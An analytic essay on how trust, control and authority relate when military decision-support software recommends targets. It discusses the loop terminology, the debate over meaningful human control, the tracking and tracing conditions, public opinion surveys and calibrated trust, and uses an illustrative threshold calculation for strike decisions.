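# Trust and control in human supervision of military AI: who decides when a machine recommends

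## Trust, control and authority when a machine recommends a target

Armed forces increasingly use software that sorts through intelligence and recommends what to attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists several such programs: the American Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision, machine learning and data from many sources to help identify targets; Israel's Gospel and Lavender; and a few Ukrainian systems that combine battlefield sensor data. Officials who discuss such software tend to assure people that a human stays involved and makes the decision that matters. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes versions of this assurance from the Pentagon, the CIA and a British air chief marshal.

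The assurance confuses whether the person believes the recommendation with whether the person can decide what happens next. An officer's belief in a recommendation does not determine whether she can stop the attack that follows from it.

### One building, one officer

Suppose a program combines drone video, phone intercepts and a log of visitors, marks a two-storey building at the edge of a town as a military headquarters, and attaches a confidence score. An officer must approve any air strike on the building.

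Her trust is her expectation that the program will perform as required, though she cannot be certain it will. She need not believe anything about what the program wants. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for a British defence think tank, treats positive expectations about performance as enough for trust, because some critics think the word makes no sense for a thing without intentions. She relies on the program when she acts on its output. Trust and reliance usually go together, but she might approve the strike because her commander is impatient, or because she has nothing else to go on, while privately doubting the program.

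Control is her practical power to determine whether and how anyone acts on the recommendation. To have it, she needs time, some information from outside the program, and a working way to call off the strike. Authority is the recognised right to make the decision, which law, orders or rank assign to her. A general may have the authority to approve strikes on headquarters and never look at the video. An analyst three levels down who leaves the building off the list controls the outcome, even though he has no authority to spare it. Under US policy, several people share the job. The Department of Defense requires appropriate care and compliance with the law of war from those who authorise, direct or carry out the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

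Buildings are hard for software to assess because, while a barracks is military by nature, a house or a school becomes a lawful target mainly through how people use it. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog gives the example of a system that looks for temporary command centres. The system may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity if its training data do not reflect local religious or cultural practice.

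The laws of war put three duties on an attacker. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions mean taking constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is what it seems to be. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that attackers must exhaust the precautions before and during any weighing of proportionality, so the officer cannot skip verification just because a headquarters is a valuable target.

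### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The program in this example is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends an assessment or action, which a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three functions of decision-support systems: describing, predicting and prescribing. A program that describes might report that forty vehicles stopped at a building last week. One that predicts might estimate when the next meeting there will take place, and one that prescribes nominates the building for attack and perhaps suggests which bomb to use. An officer who gets only the vehicle counts has to form her own judgement, whereas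 one who gets a nomination starts from a judgement already made and has to find reasons against it.

The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the systems therefore need different safeguards. For an autonomous weapon, people can limit the types of target, the area and the length of the mission in advance, and keep a means of shutting it down. For a decision-support system, the safeguard is a user who can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

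Balis and O'Neill are suspicious of the distinction between decision support and autonomous attack. They argue that the phrase "decision support" gives a "reassuring illusion" that the machine is merely helping. If algorithms mined, sifted and interpreted all the data behind a lethal decision, they ask, does the human who made it exercise any more agency than in an attack the machine carries out alone? Their suspicion seems too strong in the case of the building, since the officer could still prevent the strike by refusing. But they have identified a weakness in her veto, because she can only use it well if she knows something the program has not already filtered for her.

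A single machine can also fall into either category, depending on its mode. Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the same hardware engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun therefore want policymakers to consider how a force configures a system and what approvals the force requires, as well as what the system is.

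The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and that the American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets more than on the technology's sophistication. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the American definition includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to fire. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive underlying this definition within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

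### The targeting cycle

The officer's approval comes late in the targeting process. Military manuals describe this process as a cycle and divide it into different phases, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into four.

In the first phase, commanders set aims, such as disrupting the enemy's command in this district. In the second, staff identify targets, check them, put them on a list and work out how to attack them. During this phase, the program nominates the building, an analyst may look at the evidence again, and someone estimates how many civilians a given bomb would endanger. In the third phase, execution, the attacking force locates the target again and strikes it. In the fourth, staff assess the damage and whether the strike achieved its purpose. The phases overlap and feed back into each other, and sometimes they all happen at once.

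An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase, where it carries out a general decision about target types that people made earlier. Decision-support systems are used in more phases. Blanchard and Bruun found reports of programs that nominate and rank targets and help to plan attacks in the second phase. They describe others that track targets during the mission and assess damage after it. They thought that real help from these systems in setting the overall aims was still mostly an aspiration in 2025.

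The officer's approval can settle only part of the decision to attack. Before the building reached her, one person chose headquarters as a category worth attacking, another chose the data from which the program learned what a headquarters looks like, and a third set the score above which a building goes on the list. The program's ranking also influences which buildings anyone examines. She can refuse the nomination in front of her, but she has no say over evidence that the program ranked too low to show.

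### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an action. DiNapoli traces the term to at least 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Later usage added a middle case, the human on the loop. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With the human out of the loop (some say off it), nobody gives input or supervises.

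In the example of the building, the officer is "in the loop" if she has to press approve before the strike can happen. "On the loop" might mean that the strike goes ahead after a countdown unless she cancels it. Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person on the loop may have only a veto with a time limit. The officer would be out of the loop if the program sent the coordinates straight to an armed drone and nobody watched. If she is distracted, asleep or unsure and does nothing, the building is spared when she is in the loop but destroyed when she is on it.

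DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop these terms. One of his complaints is that the same system can get different labels depending on where you draw the loop. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because she steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead, she is on the loop, because the system brakes and accelerates while she watches.

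His other complaint, which seems more damaging, is that the terms place a person somewhere in a process without setting any standard for what the person must be able to do there. He gives the example of C-RAM, an American gun system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human certifies the target but has very little time before the gun fires, and a former operator of a version of the system said that the human "just presses the button". Some writers say that person is in the loop and others say he is really out of it. Bode likewise warns that a human in the loop can be there only for reassurance, with no effect on the decision. Critics who think this way generally prefer to ask for meaningful human control, the standard that humans must have informed and effective control over the use of force, beyond a formal power to approve it. The loop terms are still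 useful for showing whether an attack goes ahead when the person does nothing, but they don't show whether the person had the time and information to do anything else.

### Two professions, two vocabularies

Part of the confusion arises because different professions describe the relationship they want between people and AI in different terms. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, the summary of his 2022 article, McFarland observes that people who build AI speak of trust, while lawyers and diplomats speak of control. The builders try to make systems trustworthy and to give users an appropriate level of trust in them, and they accept that some uncertainty about what a system will do is unavoidable. The lawyers and diplomats want to be sure that a responsible human can reliably guide what the system does.

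His evidence for the second half is the UN-sponsored group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its chairperson's summary of April 2021 lists possible measures of control: limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, requirements for predictability and training, and the ability of a human to deactivate or override it. The summary also accepts that control can be effective without being direct and manual. McFarland finds that the idea of relying on trust is "almost absent" from these discussions. He adds that existing law contains almost nothing on how people must relate to their weapons. For now, the rules are emerging from the statements of governments, the design of new systems and the habits of armed forces. If engineers and diplomats work from incompatible ideas of how people and weapons relate, the rules will not suit the weapons they are meant to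 govern.

He takes his definition of trust from a contractual model in computer science, set out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2020). In this model, a "contract" is a specific behaviour that the user expects of the system in a given context. A person trusts a system to keep a contract when she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. For the officer, one contract might be that the program tells headquarters from ordinary buildings in this kind of town, and another that it shows the evidence behind each classification. She can trust the program to keep one of these contracts but not the other.

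People can trust a system that is untrustworthy or distrust one that is trustworthy, so the model includes a notion of warranted trust, meaning trust that the system's real trustworthiness causes. The test is to imagine that the program is secretly made worse and ask whether the officer's trust would fall. If it would, her trust is warranted. If she trusts the program because of its crisp maps and handsome interface, her trust would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the program happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that contractual trust does not by itself imply appropriate trust, because a person's beliefs about a system may have little to do with how trustworthy it is.

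In one respect, Jacovi and colleagues' model of trust does not quite fit targeting. It requires that the person who trusts face a risk, and their example is a loan officer who may lose money on a bad credit score. A military officer who approves a wrong strike risks blame, a failed mission and a guilty conscience, but the people in the building risk their lives and never agreed to any contract. The trust between officer and program may therefore be sound without taking account of those with the most at stake, which is one reason lawyers keep returning to control.

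McFarland found very little work on how trust and control affect each other in military AI, so he borrows, cautiously, from research on organisations. *Trust and Control Interrelations*, by Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, reviews the two popular views in that field. On the substitution view, more of one means less need for the other, so a firm that trusts its partner spends less on monitoring. There is some support for this inside work teams, where colleagues who trust each other monitor each other less, but Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema report no consistent evidence that trust and formal control replace each other. On the complementary view, the two can strengthen each other, because clear rules and measurements create a track record on which people can base their trust.

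The building example illustrates both patterns. A commander who comes to trust the program drops the second analyst, so trust replaces a control. Or the commander orders staff to log every recommendation and what the strike turned out to have hit, and after six months the record shows how much trust the program deserves. Not all of the organisational research applies to machines, though. One explanation for why strict rules damage trust is that they take away people's freedom to decide what works best. That explanation doesn't carry over to a classifier, which has no feelings about supervision. The argument from track records carries over much better because it doesn't depend on the machine having feelings.

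McFarland would reconcile trust and control by dividing the work between the law and designers. The law should set limits and interfere no more than necessary in how designers and operators stay within them. Designers should make sure that operators never need to trust a system beyond those limits. This would work only if lawyers wrote the limits in terms that match how people trust machines, and he expects it to affect weapons reviews and accountability rules. A limit for the building might be that no strike is allowed unless a person has checked recent video from a separate source for civilians. Within that limit, the officer could trust the program to sort through a month of recordings.

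The proposal is sensible but leaves open where the limits should fall, which is what governments are arguing about. It also seems to suit autonomous weapons better than decision support. A commander can limit where and when a weapon operates. With a decision-support system, the officer's control consists of her judgement, which depends on information that the program selected. Balis and O'Neill point out that AI may determine what people see without revealing what it left out. Requiring the officer to approve every strike does not limit her trust in the program if the program also supplies most of her grounds for approving. The separate video in the example limits that trust much more than the approval does.

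### High and low trust, high and low control

*Between Trust and Control* (Das and Teng, 1998), an article on business alliances, treats trust and control as parallel concepts and as distinct sources of one partner's confidence in another. If that also holds for machines, a human supervisor should be able to have plenty of either without the other, and the military examples suggest this is possible.

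An officer who has watched the program do well on similar buildings, and who has an hour to spare and her own drone overhead, looks for herself, agrees and approves. She has both high trust and high control. A C-RAM operator may trust his gun just as much, and with good reason, but he has only moments to react, so his control is low. If the system has picked out the wrong object, he will probably find out afterwards.

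An officer can distrust a program's recommendations and still lack control over the decision. For example, she may have seen the program mistake bakeries for supply depots, but her standing orders require her to forward every building above a certain score, the queue is long, and nobody reads her comments. She forwards the building, relying on the program without trusting it. Anyone who looked only at the approval log would think she trusted it.

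The remaining combination is low trust with high control. An example is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The crew already had the power to decide, so more control over the machine would not have saved the passengers, though better-placed trust in it might have.

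### A threshold for acting

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate trust, control and authority. Say that a correct strike on the building is worth V, that a wrong one costs C, and that holding fire counts as zero. Let p be the probability that the building really is a headquarters. Striking gains V with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

pV − (1 − p)C

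and this is above zero only when

p > C / (C + V).

Suppose that a wrong strike is twenty times as bad as a correct one is good, so C = 20V. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%. An officer who is rightly 90% confident in the classification should decline to strike, even though the program is very probably right, because the expected value of striking is 0.9V − 0.1 × 20V, or −1.1V. Over a hundred such buildings, ninety correct strikes would gain 90V and ten wrong ones would lose 200V.

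The formula illustrates who contributes what to a decision, but it is not a legal test. The law sets no fixed ratio for weighing the value of hitting a headquarters against the harm of hitting a school. Proportionality also applies when the program has identified the building correctly, since there may be families next door. An officer in doubt usually has a third option that the formula omits, to wait and find out more, and the duty of precautions may require her to take it.

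An officer's trust in the program affects the value they use for p, which may differ from the score on the screen. Suppose the program shows 97%, but only 90% of the buildings it scores at 97% in towns like this one turn out to be military. An officer with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand, uses 90% and declines, while a colleague who uses the displayed 97% approves.

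The colleague's mistake shows automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues, who found it less often in West Point cadets than in the general public, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated output that is better than the alternative. An officer who marks every recommendation down to 60% will never approve a strike at this threshold, even if 98% is justified. In this example, that error is safer for whoever is in the building, but on the Vincennes the crew rejected output that would have spared the aircraft.

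Control is separate from trust. An officer can trust the machine to the right degree, settle on 90%, compare it with 95% and reach the right answer, yet still have no control over the strike because the aircraft has already released its bomb.

Authority affects the decision through C and V, which the officer does not normally choose. If headquarters decides that a wrong strike is only five times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%. The same officer, with the same building and the same 90% probability, should now approve. Headquarters can get a similar result by deciding that holding fire does harm too. If C stays at 20V but leaving a real enemy headquarters standing counts as a loss of 5V, the threshold drops from 95% to 20/26, about 77%. Both decisions lower the threshold without changing the program or the officer's opinion of it.

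Commanders may never write down a C or a V, but they can set an approval threshold, the level of confidence or expected harm at which a subordinate may act on a recommendation or must send it to someone more senior. In this simple model, an 83% confidence threshold treats a wrong strike as about five times as bad as a correct one is good, and a 99% threshold treats it as ninety-nine times as bad, even if nobody has said so. Whoever sets the threshold therefore holds part of the authority over every strike made under it, including strikes that another officer signs. Kahn and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with Lavender. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that Israel's use of the program reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

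## The case for meaningful human control over each use of force

A commander who sets an approval threshold decides in advance how high the program's confidence score must be before anyone may bomb a building. Supporters of meaningful human control think a person must still make a judgement about the building itself. They hold that a person must understand each attack and be able to refuse it, and the strictest would keep this rule however reliable the program became.

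### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. The British government had just promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 found this hard to reconcile with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described a hypothetical drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

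Article 36 argued that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so requiring only that much human control would rule out no weapon. It asked for human control over individual attacks. In its view, the people who plan and launch an attack need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why a person or machine has suggested a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. One attack may include several objects, but control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need separate consideration.

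Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to make the phrase precise enough for armed forces to use. They started with a case that it should exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires every shot, but she knows nothing about the targets or the consequences, so her control is far from meaningful. After comparing this with the way people use existing weapons, they settled on three elements:

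1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it effectively.

These three elements do not require a person to approve every strike. A pilot who bombs a planned target can rely on the lawyers and staff who chose it, as long as each of them is accountable for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre also left open whether the control should apply to each attack, to the rules of engagement or to the weapon's design. Campaigners were more specific. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, published by Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic in 2016, called for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

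### Why a reliable machine would not be enough

One argument for a human veto is that people catch mistakes. If a wrong strike does twenty times as much harm as a correct one does good (C = 20V, as assumed earlier), and the program is right about 99 buildings in 100, striking all 100 is worth 99V − 20V, or 79V. An officer who spots the one mistake but also refuses ten good targets raises the total to 89V, so her veto is worthwhile even though ten of her eleven refusals were wrong. If she still refuses ten good targets but has only an even chance of spotting the mistake, the expected total is 79V, the same as without a veto.

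Now suppose the program is right 999 times in 1,000. Striking everything is worth 979V, while an officer who catches the single mistake but refuses 100 good targets gets only 899V. If the veto is only for catching mistakes, a good enough machine eventually makes it a burden. The strict view needs reasons that still hold when the error rate is very low.

Article 36 bases its argument for human control on the nature of the legal rules. It objected to the Ministry of Defence's note for treating proportionality as a hard problem that a machine could "solve", because it thinks no solution exists. Nobody can say exactly when expected civilian harm becomes excessive, and lawyers disagree about which harms and military advantages to count. The law leaves people to make a moral judgement, and it develops as they argue about those judgements. Article 36 adds that choosing to obey a rule only has value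 if you could have chosen otherwise, and hardly anyone wants to deploy a machine that is free to commit war crimes. On this view, even a program that always reached the same verdict as a good officer would not be making the judgement the law requires. A drawback of this argument is that it might forbid a machine that would kill fewer civilians than the officer does.

Another reason is accountability for mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre describe a possible future weapon that complies with the law when it works, but then malfunctions and hits the wrong target. The person who launched it did not choose that target, so perhaps nobody is responsible. Greater reliability could make this worse. A commander would be reckless to field a weapon that fails one time in ten, but probably reasonable to field one that fails one time in 100,000. If the more reliable weapon kills someone by mistake, the family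 may have nobody to accuse.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives legal and ethical reasons for human control, as well as a practical one. An autonomous weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised target profile, so its user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC (2021) warned that this difficulty in anticipating and limiting the effects endangers civilians and soldiers and could escalate a conflict. In a 2019 statement to diplomats, the ICRC said that combatants also lose the chance to make the context-specific judgements that the law requires. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, asked how injured soldiers will be spared if nobody is there to recognise that they are out of the fight. A profile such as "person with a rifle in this trench" might still fit a soldier after a bullet has disabled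 him.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) raises three ethical concerns about these weapons: the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility, and the loss of human dignity. The dignity argument depends least on error rates, since it applies to any death that no human considered, even if the target was lawful. The ICRC thought these concerns together might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people.

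Only some of this applies to a decision-support system. An officer who approves a strike on a particular building knows where the bomb will fall and roughly when, so the practical worry about unknown targets mostly disappears. The worries about judgement, responsibility and dignity disappear only if she really considers the strike, and her approval alone does not show that she did.

### Tracking and tracing

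Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer the most developed account of what would show meaningful human control. They draw on a theory from the philosophy of free will, which holds that a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot make himself go outside to help someone sees the reason to help, but his behaviour does not respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

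Tracking requires a decision-making system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It must therefore respond to the facts as well, and they take their test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that an officer uses some method to find out whether there are children at a target. The method tracks their presence if both of these are true:

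- If children were there, the method would indicate that they were.
- If no children were there, the method would not indicate that they were.

A system can have a good record and still rely on the wrong features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

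Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who had a proper moral understanding of what the system was doing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Tracing is more complicated with machines because many people share the work of designing and using them. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, so a pilot ought to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he should. If its designers made that check impossible, the responsibility may trace back to them.

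Both conditions can be applied to the two-storey building. The program might have learned to recognise headquarters by their aerials and parked vehicles. If the enemy staff moved out last night and a clinic with a radio mast and ambulances moved in, the score would stay at 97%, and the program would fail to track the most important fact, that the building is now a clinic. An officer with her own drone could correct this, because she would see the stretchers and refuse. If everything she sees comes from the program, she would approve the clinic as a target just as she would have approved the headquarters, and the human and machine together would fail the tracking test.

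Tracing can fail even though the officer's name is in the log. The engineers may know that the program is less accurate in towns like this one but not where the army uses it, while the commanders may know where they use it but not that its accuracy drops there. Nobody in the chain would then understand what approving a 97% score here meant. Investigators could question the officer because she signed the approval, but tracing requires a person who had that understanding.

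Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's, and they deny that delegating a decision to a machine always destroys responsibility for it. But they concluded that autonomous weapons would probably fail the tracking condition, because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to enough features of their surroundings. That conclusion depends on what machines can do, so a more capable machine could meet the condition. Their theory therefore gives the strict view less support than its supporters might hope, though it explains well why a formal veto is insufficient.

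### When a person keeps the veto but loses control

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the standard directly to decision-support systems. Among other roles, they want humans to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the system cannot. They argue that time pressure, too much information and pressure from superiors often prevent any real check, leaving a "procedural façade of control" even though a person always makes the final decision. Operators also have an incentive to accept the program's advice, because they can blame the program if the advice is bad but take the blame themselves if they override it and are wrong.

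Their starkest example is nuclear early warning. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more of that time to think, as its advocates hope, by processing sensor data faster. High accuracy in tests is only an average, so leaders cannot tell from it whether a particular alarm is real. A system that wrongly reports an attack once in every million readings, and takes a million readings a year, will raise about one false alarm a year. Because real nuclear attacks are so rare, almost all of its alarms will be false. Leaders would have to check each one, since a mistake could start a nuclear war.

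Checking is slow for other reasons too. Machine learning systems sometimes make errors that no human observer would make, so common sense is a poor guide to when they will fail. They are also opaque, and leaders may need to know why the system raised an alarm before they can judge whether the alarm is right. If the system detects an attack four minutes sooner but its alarm takes six minutes longer to check, leaders have two minutes less to decide than before.

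The scenario leaves out a comparison with older systems, whose alarms people also have to check. AI adds time overall only if the extra checking takes longer than the processing time it saves. A program that displayed the radar track behind its alarm might save time overall. Amoroso and colleagues claim only that checking may cancel out the gain. That seems right, and it is enough to show that a faster machine does not automatically give a person more time to decide.

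In ordinary targeting, a commander often sets the deadline, unlike in the nuclear case, where it is determined by physics. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports from Gaza of analysts who felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. A building will usually still be there in an hour, so when an officer has only seconds to consider it, somebody has generally chosen that pace and could choose a slower one.

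Their extended standard requires that people be able to assess whether the program has read the data correctly, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter its advice. They recommend that designers slow the process down at high-stakes decisions, commanders define who is responsible for what, and trainers teach operators to doubt the program as well as to use it. Enemark similarly warns the British Parliament, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, that AI could reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level without taking over every function of a weapon. However, armed forces buy these systems largely for speed, and Amoroso and colleagues accept that fear of falling behind an enemy works against everything they recommend.

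### What the public accepts

Public opinion gives the standard some support. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, including Britain. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

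In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, support fell as automation rose, and the fully autonomous system came last in all nine countries. Full autonomy also reduced support more when the system could kill. Even so, the average rating for the lethal autonomous system fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

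People who object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were clearly less supportive of the autonomous lethal system (a standardised association of −0.17) but hardly less supportive of military AI as a whole (−0.02). Jungherr and colleagues described this system as defensive and note that an offensive one would probably have met more opposition.

So the public seems to care about human control over killing, yet it largely accepts the targeting software that worries Amoroso and colleagues. The survey doesn't show whether people would accept a hurried approval, because its questions didn't mention how much time or information the person checking a target has. The lethal uses differed in task as well as in automation, which may account for part of the drop. The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where opinions about military AI might be different.

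### Too vague and too strict

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks the early advocates never specified what the standard requires. If it requires a human to be involved in every individual attack, he argues, it is a "ban in disguise", because no autonomous weapon could meet it. It would also forbid anti-missile systems that have protected ships for decades with little controversy. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defensive systems of this kind.

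Horowitz and Scharre had made a similar complaint about a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. The proposal required commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. They replied that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Almost no weapon in history has met this standard, so it cannot explain what is new about autonomy.

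Wood proposes instead that commanders exercise control before launch. An autonomous anti-tank weapon, for example, might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home, and would set strict conditions for what counts as a target. In Wood's view, the weapon then extends the commander's will, as a landmine or a long-range shell does, even though nobody can intervene after launch.

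Wood also rejects the tracking condition, using the example of a thermostat in his office that senses how warm he feels and lowers the temperature when he wears a thick sweater. A colleague visits who has a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood says that it is still under his control and that he is at fault for forgetting.

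The example seems to prove that Wood is responsible, which is different from having control. He adds that he would still have control even if he could only change the settings early in the morning. In that case, he could do nothing with the thermostat when the colleague arrived in the afternoon and started to shiver. The harm traces back to him, but the system does not track the reason that now matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have two conditions because a person can meet one without the other. The people in a targeted building need someone who can still respond to their presence.

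Defenders of meaningful human control answer the charge that it is too strict better than the charge that it is too vague. Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Article 36's Richard Moyes, denies that it ever meant direct physical control over weapons. In a passage Wood quotes, she says it is about "processes and rules created, instituted, and governed by humans". This allows anti-missile guns, but it also gives up much of the strict view, since a commander can write rules long before any particular attack.

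Much of the remaining dispute is about how large "an attack" can be. Article 36 allowed one attack to include several objects, and Wood notes that the law of war can treat a larger concerted effort as a single attack. A crew has plausibly judged the whole attack if it switches on its anti-missile gun for a ten-minute raid, but not if it leaves the gun on for a month while fishing boats and airliners come and go. In 2013, Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on where to set such limits.

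Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that people had used the phrase "meaningful human control" in different ways. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposed making it more concrete by using governments' reviews of new weapons to assess whether a weapon allows for such control. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen (2023) compares the idea to safety, a broad term that gradually acquired training programmes, safety officers and technical standards. He wants engineers to design for control and evaluate it over time, counting decisions made in advance as well as those made on the spot. But he admits that a lack of control is much harder to detect than a banned chemical, because control depends on people and context as well as technology. The standard may therefore be useful as a design goal before inspectors can enforce it as a prohibition.

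Wood is much closer to the defenders on decision support. He worries that people will "offload" their will to such systems, deferring to recommendations until they become cogs in a machine. He argues that the user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the engagement beforehand, whereas the user of a decision-support system gets involved after the program has given its answer. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a careful commander against a careless officer, and Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent the problem. Still, a leading critic of human control over each autonomous attack agrees that an officer can approve every strike without controlling any of them.

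## The case for trust matched to tested performance

The program might have sifted a month of video from 40 cameras before it nominated the two-storey building. That is 28,800 hours, which an analyst working eight hours a day would need almost ten years to watch. The officer cannot redo this work, so her approval will rest partly on things she has not checked. People who favour calibrated trust therefore want her to rely on the program where its record justifies it, and to check or refuse its output elsewhere.

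Calibrated trust would also help the officer use her time better. If she has ten hours for 100 nominations and treats them all alike, each gets six minutes. If tests have shown that the program is dependable on 80 of them and poor on the other 20, she can spend two minutes on each of the 80 and 22 minutes on each of the 20. An officer who distrusts every nomination equally has no reason to divide her time this way and will probably miss more of the program's mistakes.

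Commanders already depend on people whose work they cannot fully inspect. Balis and O'Neill point out that commanders have trusted fallible humans for millennia, and warn against setting an impossibly high bar for technology. Wood (2026) observes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that human minds are opaque too, and people trust each other anyway. Often they trust a role more than a person. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people who supervise machines, note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Testing might give people a similar reason to trust software. The comparison has limits, however, because a commander can ask an analyst to explain herself, and because copies of a program may all make the same mistake, which a group of analysts would not.

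### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, leads people to misuse the system. The cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Distrust, or trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, leads people to neglect a useful tool, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

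Someone can judge a system's average performance correctly and still misjudge when to use it, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust follows the performance of particular functions, or changes in performance over time and between situations.

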